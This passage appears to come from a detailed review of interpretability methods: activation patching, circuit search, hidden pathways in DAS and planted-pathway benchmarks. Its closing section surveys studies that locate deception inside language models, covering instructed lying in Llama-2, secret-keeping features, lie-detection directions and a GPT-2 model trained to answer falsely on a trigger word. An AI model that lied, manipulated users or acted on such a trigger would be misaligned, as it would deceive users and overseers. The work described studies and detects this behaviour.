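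### Two search methods on six tasks

Li and Subramani used two refined versions of attribution patching to find their task circuits. Their five models had up to 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were:

- two-digit addition
- evaluating Boolean expressions
- the two-names task
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
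- an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the clean and corrupted prompts. RelP uses the gradient at the corrupted prompt but changes the backward pass, for example by treating attention patterns as fixed.

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the search method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task under EAP-IG did. The two methods' component scores on the same example were also only weakly correlated (0.36).

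Part of the explanation is that EAP-IG mostly selects whole MLP layers, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. Each model has only 26 MLP layers, and a circuit made from the top 10% of components contains 24. A method that nearly always selects MLP layers will therefore produce similar circuits for any task.

The *specificity gap* is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. The table shows this gap alongside the share of a single example's circuit that the task circuit covers.

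| Parts | Method | Share of an example's circuit covered (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but neither kind of circuit is a good basis for claims about how the model does addition, including on a particular sum. Some large components are specialised for addition, though. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

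In the two-names task, a circuit shared across sentences can leave out the computation that determines the answer. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on one Gemma model, using features from sparse autoencoders. When they ablated the 256 features that recurred across the sentences, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each sentence's own top features, the right name became at least 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

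The replacement value made little difference in Li and Subramani's tests. They used zero ablation, and when they repeated the tests with averages instead of zeros, the losses in accuracy from ablating the large parts had a correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. So the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found doesn't affect every conclusion equally. A broad comparison between kinds of circuit can stay the same when the replacement value changes, even if a single faithfulness score doesn't.

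The disagreement between the search methods is harder to classify. They may partly measure different things, since RelP estimates the effect of denoising, whereas EAP-IG averages over the path between the two prompts. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, so it would miss an S-inhibition head's effect on where the name movers attend, which is the head's main function in GPT-2 small. But both methods are supposed to approximate patching, so either could be wrong about a given component. The models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, few enough to patch one by one on a sample of prompts. Patching the components on which the methods disagree would show how much of the disagreement is error.

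Li and Subramani also consider whether the circuits for different tasks might overlap because all six tasks need the same general-purpose components, rather than because the search failed. In one Llama model, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

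### Many circuits that pass the same test

Two researchers who use the same prompts, replacement values and metric, and make no approximations, could still report different circuits and both be right. Méloux and colleagues showed this with the small XOR network, which contained 85 working sub-networks. They also tried the opposite approach, proposing just two algorithms and then looking for alignments with the network. They found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

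Small increases in network size made the problem much worse. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, they found 3,209 circuits that worked equally well.

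More demanding tests can narrow the choice of circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in the series "Which Circuit is it?", compares candidate circuits in a toy network by patching in four ways. Two of the tests denoise and noise the circuit itself, and several candidates scored perfectly on both. The other two apply the same patches to everything outside the circuit, and a single set of nodes scored best on these. A circuit may restore the answer on its own, but if the rest of the network can do so too, the circuit leaves out other components that can produce the answer.

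That still left several ways to connect the chosen nodes, all with the same scores. The post suggests that activation-based methods may have reached their limit and that the next step is to examine the weights. This may be too pessimistic, because the comparison used only four inputs, and circuits that agree on those could easily differ on others.

Whether the remaining ties matter depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control the model can accept several explanations, provided each works. But two circuits that agree on every tested prompt may lead to different predictions about a new one, and a researcher who has found only one of them won't know there is anything to check.

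## Activations the model would never produce

A patch can produce exactly the answer that a hypothesis predicts and still mislead, because the model may reach that answer through a mechanism it doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Lin and Liu therefore want researchers to state the assumption that their patches don't activate normally dormant circuits. The risk comes from off-distribution activations, which are internal states that natural inputs never or very rarely produce.

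An experimenter can easily create such activations by accident. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The experimenter takes the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second neuron's value from (0, 1). The patched activation is (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, so the two values never occur together naturally even though each occurs on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes rules this out.

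Grant and colleagues also compared natural activations in Llama language models with activations altered by three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution. They add that this doesn't by itself make the methods invalid or the findings from them wrong.

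### A silent unit that gives the right answer

They use a small network to show how such a patch can mislead. Four values, $x_1$ to $x_4$, feed into three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The experimenter adds this difference to each class-B activation to see whether the network's answer changes to A.

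| Activation | Values | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class-B case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class-B case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

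The patch works both times. In the first case, however, the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is inactive on all four natural activations. The network normally recognises class A through $u_1$ and $u_2$, and neither is active here. A researcher who saw only the answer would think the patch had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

Only the first class-B case switches on the silent unit. The second class-B case gets its score from $u_1$, as the first class-A case does, but it isn't quite natural either, because its $x_4$ is 0.5, left over from class B. Without that, $u_1$ would be exactly 0.

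As a check, Grant and colleagues propose moving the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. In both cases that average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the patch no longer works. They conclude that the original patch succeeded because it left the natural range. But the check also makes the patch fail in the second case, which never used $u_3$. And since (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the only weighted average of the two class-A activations that the network doesn't put in class A, the table is better evidence for the hidden route than this check is.

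### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural activations *divergence* and describe two kinds. Divergence is *harmless* if it doesn't affect the computation that the claim is about. For example, if the next layer computes $a - b$ and $2a - 2b$, adding 1 to both $a$ and $b$ leaves both results unchanged, even if no input would produce the new values.

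Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that interventions can activate but natural inputs do not. It is also pernicious if it causes a change that appears only in some contexts. To illustrate such a change, Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third class, C, to the small network. With the first class-B case patched, the network still outputs A at low context values. Between 0.75 and 1 it outputs C, which it would not do without the patch, so testing only low values would miss the change.

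Whether divergence does harm depends on the claim. In the subtraction example, it doesn't affect a claim about the layer's results, but it undermines a claim about how much $a$ alone contributes, because that contribution changed. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. Unit $u_3$ is *a* pathway to answer A but not *the* pathway, so any prediction about how the network will treat new inputs fails if it relies on $u_3$ being *the* pathway.

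### A direction made from two halves

The small network had three units to inspect, but methods such as DAS search a space of thousands of dimensions for one direction that changes the answer when its value is swapped between runs. For the swap to work, the direction's value must differ between the two prompts, and changing it must affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that these two properties can come from two unrelated directions. One is *disconnected*, so its value differs between prompts but nothing later in the network depends on it. The other is *dormant*, so it could affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs. Patching along the sum of the two carries the difference from the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

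One example is a simple network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units take the values $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. All the information passes through $h_3$, since $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant.

Suppose an experimenter runs the model on $x = 1$ and patches in a value from a run with $x = 5$, along the direction that adds $h_1$ and $h_2$. The patch changes the sum $h_1 + h_2$ from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference $h_1 - h_2$ at 1, so $h_1$ becomes 3 and $h_2$ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched $h_3$. But $h_3$ is still 1, and the change came entirely through $h_2$, which is otherwise always 0.

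Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position signal, which steers the name movers away from either the first or the second name. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and, separately, the neurons of MLP layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but isn't part of the circuit. They then repeated each patch without the disconnected part of the direction. A fall of more than 100% in the table means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

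| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

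Patching one direction inside the MLP layer removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, even though patching the whole layer slightly increases that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The residual stream direction loses little of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to how the model works.

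They also repeated the MLP search with random weights in place of the trained ones, adding the resulting change to the real layer's output. The search found a direction with an even larger effect. That direction can't reflect anything the layer had learned, and the same is true of Sutter and colleagues' maps on untrained Pythia models.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so some pattern of neuron activations can write almost any vector to the stream, including vectors the layer never writes in practice. The neurons also respond to information passing through the stream, even when nothing later depends on their response. Any unused MLP layer between two communicating components may therefore contain both halves.

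They found the same pattern in 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. Patching a trained direction often changed the recalled fact, while patching the whole MLP layer did almost nothing. They also proved that a small edit to the layer's weights can reproduce the effect of any such patch at the patched token. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could overwrite a fact at almost any layer.

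### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that the phenomenon exists but reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that correctly describes how a network encodes something will often have a disconnected part too, and removing that part can weaken the direction's effect.

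Wu and colleagues apply the test to $h_3$ in the copying network, the unit that everybody agrees carries the input to the output. Without its disconnected part, the patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction fails. But it fails only because they don't rescale the remaining part, which is shorter than the original direction, to length 1. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale it, and say this would make the failure worse. In fact, rescaling gives $h = (1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so $h_3$ passes. The combined direction passes too, because only one direction can affect this network's output. The example therefore shows that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, not that it rejects good ones.

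A second, stronger argument is that the network can be seen as computing $x - x + x$, with two copies of the input on the way to the output. If we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the combined direction becomes a single unit that carries $x$, just as $h_3$ does. Linear algebra doesn't favour either set of axes, so to prefer $h_3$ we need some other reason to treat the original units as the real parts of the network. In GPT-2 small, we have such a reason to treat MLP layer 8 as a separate part, because earlier experiments found that it plays little role in the task.

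Wu and colleagues also question the evidence. Reversing 4.2% of answers looks to them like a failed search, whereas their own search in the residual stream reversed about 70%. A large relative fall in logit difference can also have little effect on the output. If the probability of one name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads contribute to the answer in this task, so changing just one component will rarely reverse it.

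The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so the search only had to make the model output one particular answer. Wu and colleagues sensibly recommend training on many examples and testing on others, but this doesn't remove the problem in the two-names task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

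Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. The two sides largely agree about the residual stream, where both found that the position signal appears at layer 8. They disagree about whether a direction that can control an answer counts as part of how the model works. The MLP direction has modest success at controlling the answer, but the random-weights result is a good reason to reject it as an explanation of how GPT-2 small normally chooses between "Mary" and "John".

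### Planting pathways to get exact labels

Neither side could say how often patches succeed through the wrong mechanism, because in an ordinary model nobody knows which successes those are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B.

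In one of the two main tasks, the model gets a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" and has to rank "are" above "is" as the next word. In the other, it gets a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" and has to rank "he" above "she". An intervention succeeds if it makes the model give the answer that fits the other prompt in the pair.

Each planted unit watches one direction in the input to a later MLP layer. Liu and Chen recorded the highest value in that direction on any prompt in the benchmark and set the unit's threshold slightly above it. The unit is therefore silent on every one of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. When a patch pushes the value over the threshold, the unit fires and can change the answer. They planted 24 units at a time and tried four types of pathway:

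- **Silent:** new units that directly raise or lower the logits.
- **Hijack:** extra input to one existing neuron with a strong effect on the answer.
- **Distributed:** extra input spread over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, with each neuron held within its normal range.

In the first three types, at least one neuron takes a value outside its normal range, so Liu and Chen call them visible. In the last type, each neuron's value is normal and only the combination is unusual, just as it is not unusual for an adult to be 1.95 metres tall or to weigh 50 kilograms, but it is unusual to be both.

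To decide whether a success was false, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways and ran the same intervention again. If the answer flipped back, they labeled the success false. No label for an unmodified model could be this exact. But the label uses a narrow sense of "natural" that covers only the benchmark's templated sentences. The planted units are inactive on those sentences, but other text might well activate them.

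### Why distance is a poor warning sign

An obvious way to find false successes is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two measures: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations, which Grant and colleagues had used. They scored each measure by AUROC, which is above 0.5 if false successes tend to lie farther away than genuine ones.

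On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every type of pathway, so false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On the agreement task, neither measure exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen's explanation is that many planted units push towards the expected answer, so a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to produce that answer. A genuine success often needs a larger change.

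The same measures look much better if one includes interventions that failed to produce the expected answer, but researchers usually base their claims on the ones that succeeded. With the failures included, the nearest-neighbour distance scores between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding interventions dominated by a planted pathway.

*Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how widely activations normally spread in each direction, scored from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses this distance. It flags an activation more than 2 units from the average and labels the divergence pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect. The threshold as written seems far too low, because if activations follow a normal distribution in 64 dimensions, a typical natural one is already about 8 units from the average.

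### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen propose looking at what happens after the patch. For every later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run with every neuron held inside its range, layer by layer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears:

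$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{preference lost through clamping}}{\text{typical preference on natural prompts}}.$$

Suppose a patch gives "she" a lead of 4 logits over "he", and clamping activity to its normal range cuts the lead to 1. If the typical lead on natural prompts is 3, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so out-of-range activity added as much to the lead as the typical lead itself. If nothing leaves its normal range, the score is 0, however strange the patched activation looks. The score is only an estimate of the contribution from out-of-range activity, because later layers may partly repair the effect of the clamping.

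The table gives the results for successful interventions on the gender task. The last column uses a variant that first replaces each layer's activations with a similar combination based on their 30 closest natural neighbours.

| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, all pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Neighbour variant, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
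| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The good results on visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because clamping there is almost the same operation that defines the label. A planted silent unit has a natural range of exactly 0, so clamping switches it off. Liu and Chen call these pathways a sanity check and treat in-range pathways as the real test. On in-range pathways, plain clamping is unreliable in the three larger models. The neighbour variant helps in both Pythia models but is no better than chance on the gender task in Qwen.

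On the agreement task, plain clamping scored 0.94 on in-range pathways in GPT-2 small but only 0.63 to 0.65 in the larger models, where the variant scored 0.75 to 0.85. Results from a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one on a different graphics processor, false successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853. Their conclusions are based on averages over many configurations.

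### Trained searches take the planted routes

A patch that copies an activation might trigger a hidden pathway by chance, but a search that adjusts its direction until the answer changes is much more likely to find one. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the models with planted pathways and counted how many of its successes got more than half of their preference from those pathways.

| Model | Gender, visible pathways | Gender, in-range pathways | Agreement, visible pathways | Agreement, in-range pathways |
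|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the gender task with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of the successes came mainly through the planted route. The shares were lower on the agreement task, where the models' own signal is stronger. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about the model's usual mechanism if an easier hidden route is available.

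Liu and Chen also kept the search from using the model's main natural directions and the direction DAS had found before they planted any pathways. With visible pathways, the search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples. All of those successes in GPT-2 small, and nearly all in Qwen, came mainly through planted pathways.

Makelov and colleagues recommended searching the residual stream because earlier components can't bypass a patch there, but can bypass a patch to an MLP layer. Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, so this precaution doesn't protect against hidden pathways later in the network.

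### How much of this happens in unmodified models

The planted pathways were built to be easy to trigger. Pushing a unit's input one standard deviation past its threshold typically moves the logit difference by about 3 or, for the in-range type, by about 30 before clipping. A real network may have no pathway this easy to trigger, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the same models with nothing planted, adding the two-names task for three of them. They counted a success as relying on out-of-range activity if its score was above 1.

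The results support the use of patching. At most 0.8% of successes relied on such activity in any of the 11 combinations of model and task, whether the method was full patches, average differences, DAS, or DAS mixed with a random direction. For full patches, which copy a whole activation from another run, the figure was zero in all 11. Patched activations that lay farther from the natural ones were hardly more likely to get a high score.

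In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from its original direction and from the direction in which activations vary most. It still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes scored above 1, the range that would have suggested a hidden pathway. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that the model spreads information over many directions, so a search can still find a genuine signal without the most obvious direction.

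Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. On the agreement task, about 30% of the restricted search's successes scored above 1 (49 of 154 when Liu and Chen excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 when they excluded four). On the gender task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 did, and on the two-names task none did. All of these cases occurred at the final token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons driven beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they have no exact label. Self-repair could also have distorted the scores.

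Liu and Chen tested the check by applying the same threshold to known false successes in the models with planted pathways. The check flagged between 80% and 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against visible pathways but almost no evidence about in-range ones. If 30% of all successes depended on in-range pathways and the check flagged 2.6% of those, it would flag only about 0.8% of all successes, which is the highest rate Liu and Chen observed for the standard methods.

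That calculation shows only what the data allow, and there is some reason to expect the actual figure to be lower. On the gender task, DAS took in-range routes much less often than visible ones, even though Liu and Chen had made their input ten times stronger to offset the clipping. But the check covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and only every second later layer in the two largest models, so it would miss a pathway through attention heads or other positions.

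### Keeping patches close to natural activations

The simplest precaution is resampling, which takes replacement values from real runs. The lack of problems with full patches suggests that this works well for whole activations. It is less helpful for parts of activations, since two natural values can form an unnatural pair, as in the disc example. It also doesn't solve the problem with the combined direction in the copying network, where the patched value already comes from a real run.

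*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists several controls, including naturally occurring replacement values, edits that should have no effect, and edits of the same size in other directions. The last two can expose a patch that works only by disturbing the network, but are less likely to expose one that pushes the network very precisely into a hidden pathway.

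Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the *counterfactual latent loss*, to DAS training. Suppose a swap is meant to produce an activation that represents "Mary was named first" and "John gives the drink". They average natural activations from prompts where both are true, and penalise the swapped activation for differing from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate.

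In a simulated classification task, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a modified version of this loss alone. Divergence along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the success rate stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes not used to find them. But the loss reduces distance at the patched site, and in Liu and Chen's experiments the false successes often had the smaller distances. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Nobody seems to have tested the loss on models with planted hidden pathways.

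Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. On the gender task in GPT-2 small with visible pathways, this on-manifold penalty cut the share of DAS successes that came mainly through planted routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. This is the most promising result so far, but it comes from one layer of one small model.

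The penalty worked because the search could use the model's own mechanism instead of planted pathways. When Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the genuine directions, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still came mainly through planted pathways. If a researcher looks for a concept where the model doesn't represent it, the penalty may leave only false successes.

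### What would settle how common the problem is

Researchers most urgently need a test that reliably finds in-range pathways they have planted in models. Without one, a low measured rate of hidden pathways in an unmodified model could mean either that they are rare or that they are hard to detect. The test should also cover attention heads and every token position.

The Qwen candidates could be tested sooner. Liu and Chen took their natural ranges from the same templated sentences that they patched, so "outside the normal range" means only "outside the range for these sentences". Someone could run the model on a large sample of ordinary text and look for passages where the same neurons reach the same values together. If such passages exist, ablating those neurons there would show whether the model's predictions depend on them in a similar way. If they do, the patch would have used a mechanism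 that the model does use, just not on the benchmark. If a very large sample contained no such passages, the case for a hidden pathway would be much stronger.

Estimating how often published findings are affected would also require rerunning a representative sample of them and reporting the results for copied activations and trained directions separately. Liu and Chen's results suggest that the rates could differ greatly. A single overall rate would overstate the problem for ordinary patching and understate it for searches like the restricted DAS in Qwen.

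## Experiments that link model components to deception

Deception is harder to score than the two-names task, where anyone can check whether a patch changed the answer. If a patch changes a deceptive answer, the new one might be the truth, the same lie in other words, or nonsense. Researchers also have to get the model to deceive first, by instructing it, training it or giving it something to gain.

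### Instructed lying in Llama 2

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether simple statements were true. They counted the model as lying if its accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, since it could avoid the right answers so consistently only if it could identify them. To keep the questions easy, they used only statements that a smaller Llama model classified correctly with a probability above 85%.

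They then copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs, at the last 25 tokens. Patching all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. By leaving out one head at a time on 50 statements, they found 46 heads that made a difference. Patching only those 46 raised accuracy to 83%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about scientific facts under four lying instructions.

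| Lying instruction | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with honest head outputs | Honest run with lying head outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 19.5 |
| Answer in a lying manner | 99.4 | 2.5 | 98.1 | 32.7 |
| Manipulate the user | 96.2 | 2.5 | 78.0 | 18.2 |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 96.2 | 8.2 | 88.7 | 71.1 |

The results in the other rows are impressive because the researchers chose the heads using only the first instruction. The last row shows why it helps to patch in both directions. Patching in honest outputs stops most of the lies, but patching in lying outputs usually doesn't produce lies, as in an AND gate. Results were weaker on some other topics. With the first instruction, patching in honest outputs raised accuracy on statements about inventions only from 19.7% to 40.2%, which is still below chance.

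These results, averaged over statements, show what the model does when patching sets some of its activations, which is a set-value question. The honest runs show what the model would have done with an honest instruction, which is a changed-situation question. Patching often brings accuracy close to that of the honest runs.

It is less clear what the 46 heads carry. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the change they found around these layers might concern truth, intent or just which answer word to output. The honest run presumably processed the same statement, so the patch could have copied the answer "True" rather than anything about honesty. One could test this by patching in the heads' outputs from an honest run on a statement with the opposite truth value. The model should still judge the statement in its prompt correctly if the heads carry honesty, but incorrectly if they carry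 the answer. They don't report this test or a comparison with 46 random heads.

### Features chosen because they flip the answer

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a random string such as "xhf2l1jk", told it to keep the string hidden, and had a user ask for it. They counted a response as deceptive unless it revealed the string, so a polite refusal or gibberish would count as deceptive.

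They used transcoders, which imitate the model's MLP layers with a large set of features, each with a short description. They traced connections between features from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt towards the output, and picked out features related to secrecy or negation as candidates. They then steered each candidate, amplifying it if the model had revealed the string and suppressing it if the model had not. If the response flipped, they added the feature to a list of "deception features", which grew to 112.

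A single feature fails this test if steering it leaves the response unchanged. But passing doesn't show that a feature has anything to do with deception, since any feature that disrupts the response enough could pass. To find out whether it does, one would need to know how many candidates failed and how often features unrelated to secrecy also flip the response, but Lim and colleagues report neither.

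Their main experiment steered the ten features that occurred most often, on 100 prompts:

| Original response | After suppressing the features | After amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the string secret | 100% revealed it | 50% revealed it |
| Revealed the string | None kept it secret | 21% kept it secret |

Suppression gives the better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a random string by accident. These features clearly affect whether it reveals the secret. But amplifying them, which should have made the model more secretive, made half of the secretive responses reveal the string. Suppression may simply make the model act as if it hadn't read the word "hidden". Deleting the instruction from the prompt and comparing the responses would test this.

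The control groups were 100 sets of ten other features from the same list, so every control feature had already flipped at least one response. That makes the comparison demanding in one respect, but the steering rule favored the target features. The researchers added or subtracted five times a feature's activation, which does nothing when the activation is zero. The ten target features were each active in 55% to 95% of the prompts, and the control features were active less often. The target features' advantage may therefore partly reflect how often they are active.

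Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but ranking the target group against 100 control groups can't alone give a p-value that low, because a target group with no special role would rank first about 1% of the time.

Suppressing the feature by subtracting five times its activation leaves it at −4 times its original value. Removing it would leave zero, so this experiment also doesn't show what the model would have done without the feature. It shows what the model does when the feature is set to a negative value, which transcoder features don't normally take.

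### Directions that detect lies but don't produce them

If a direction in activation space separates lies from honest answers, adding it to an honest run might produce a lie. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nyoma elicited lies with a role-play instruction to treat a false answer as true. He subtracted the average activation for honest answers from the average for lies, then added the resulting vector while the model answered eight other questions that it normally got right.

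The steered answers were incoherent, story-like text, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest. The experiment at first seemed to succeed in all eight cases because none of the answers contained the correct word. When Nyoma instead required a specific and plausible false answer, the score was 0 out of 8 at every layer and strength. Moderate steering made the model say that it wasn't sure. Subtracting the vector from lying runs did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

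The first criterion counted any sufficiently damaged answer as a lie. Nyoma reports no control using a random vector of the same length, which could have exposed this problem if it had also scored 8 out of 8. Failing all eight questions under the strict criterion is also weak evidence about how often steering works, since a method that succeeds on 30% of questions would fail all eight about 6% of the time.

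Nyoma concludes that deception is readable but not writable, and contrasts the failed steering with an average AUROC of 0.93 for detecting lies. That figure comes from a different experiment, in which classifiers trained on one model family were tested on another. The classifiers used each activation's similarity to 48 neutral prompts, not the vector that Nyoma added. They may also have relied partly on prompt length, because the lying prompts were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between two of the families remained good, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the padding and treats this result as unresolved.

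Steering worked slightly better on models trained to deceive. Nyoma trained GPT-2 small to answer questions wrongly when a trigger word appeared and correctly otherwise. Adding an honest-minus-deceptive direction raised the number of correct answers to triggered questions from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three training runs. This modest gain suggests that "not writable" is too general a conclusion.

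Other studies have found the same gap between detection and control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The direction seems to reflect how the prompts were built rather than what makes the model refuse. A hand-picked direction did better, reducing fabrication from about 70% to 40%. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a pilot that added a direction for trained dishonesty to honest models. The effects were negligible or inconsistent, which led to a new way of setting the steering strength.

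### Honest and deceptive branches of the same reasoning

An instruction to lie gives the model a reason that it may not have in ordinary use. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, never asked for deception but put models in five situations where it could pay:

- a card game in which players can misstate the cards they put down
- a maze guide paid for every instruction
- an investment adviser who earns the highest commission on the worst product
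- a seller who knows a used car's defects
- a job candidate who can invent a better offer.

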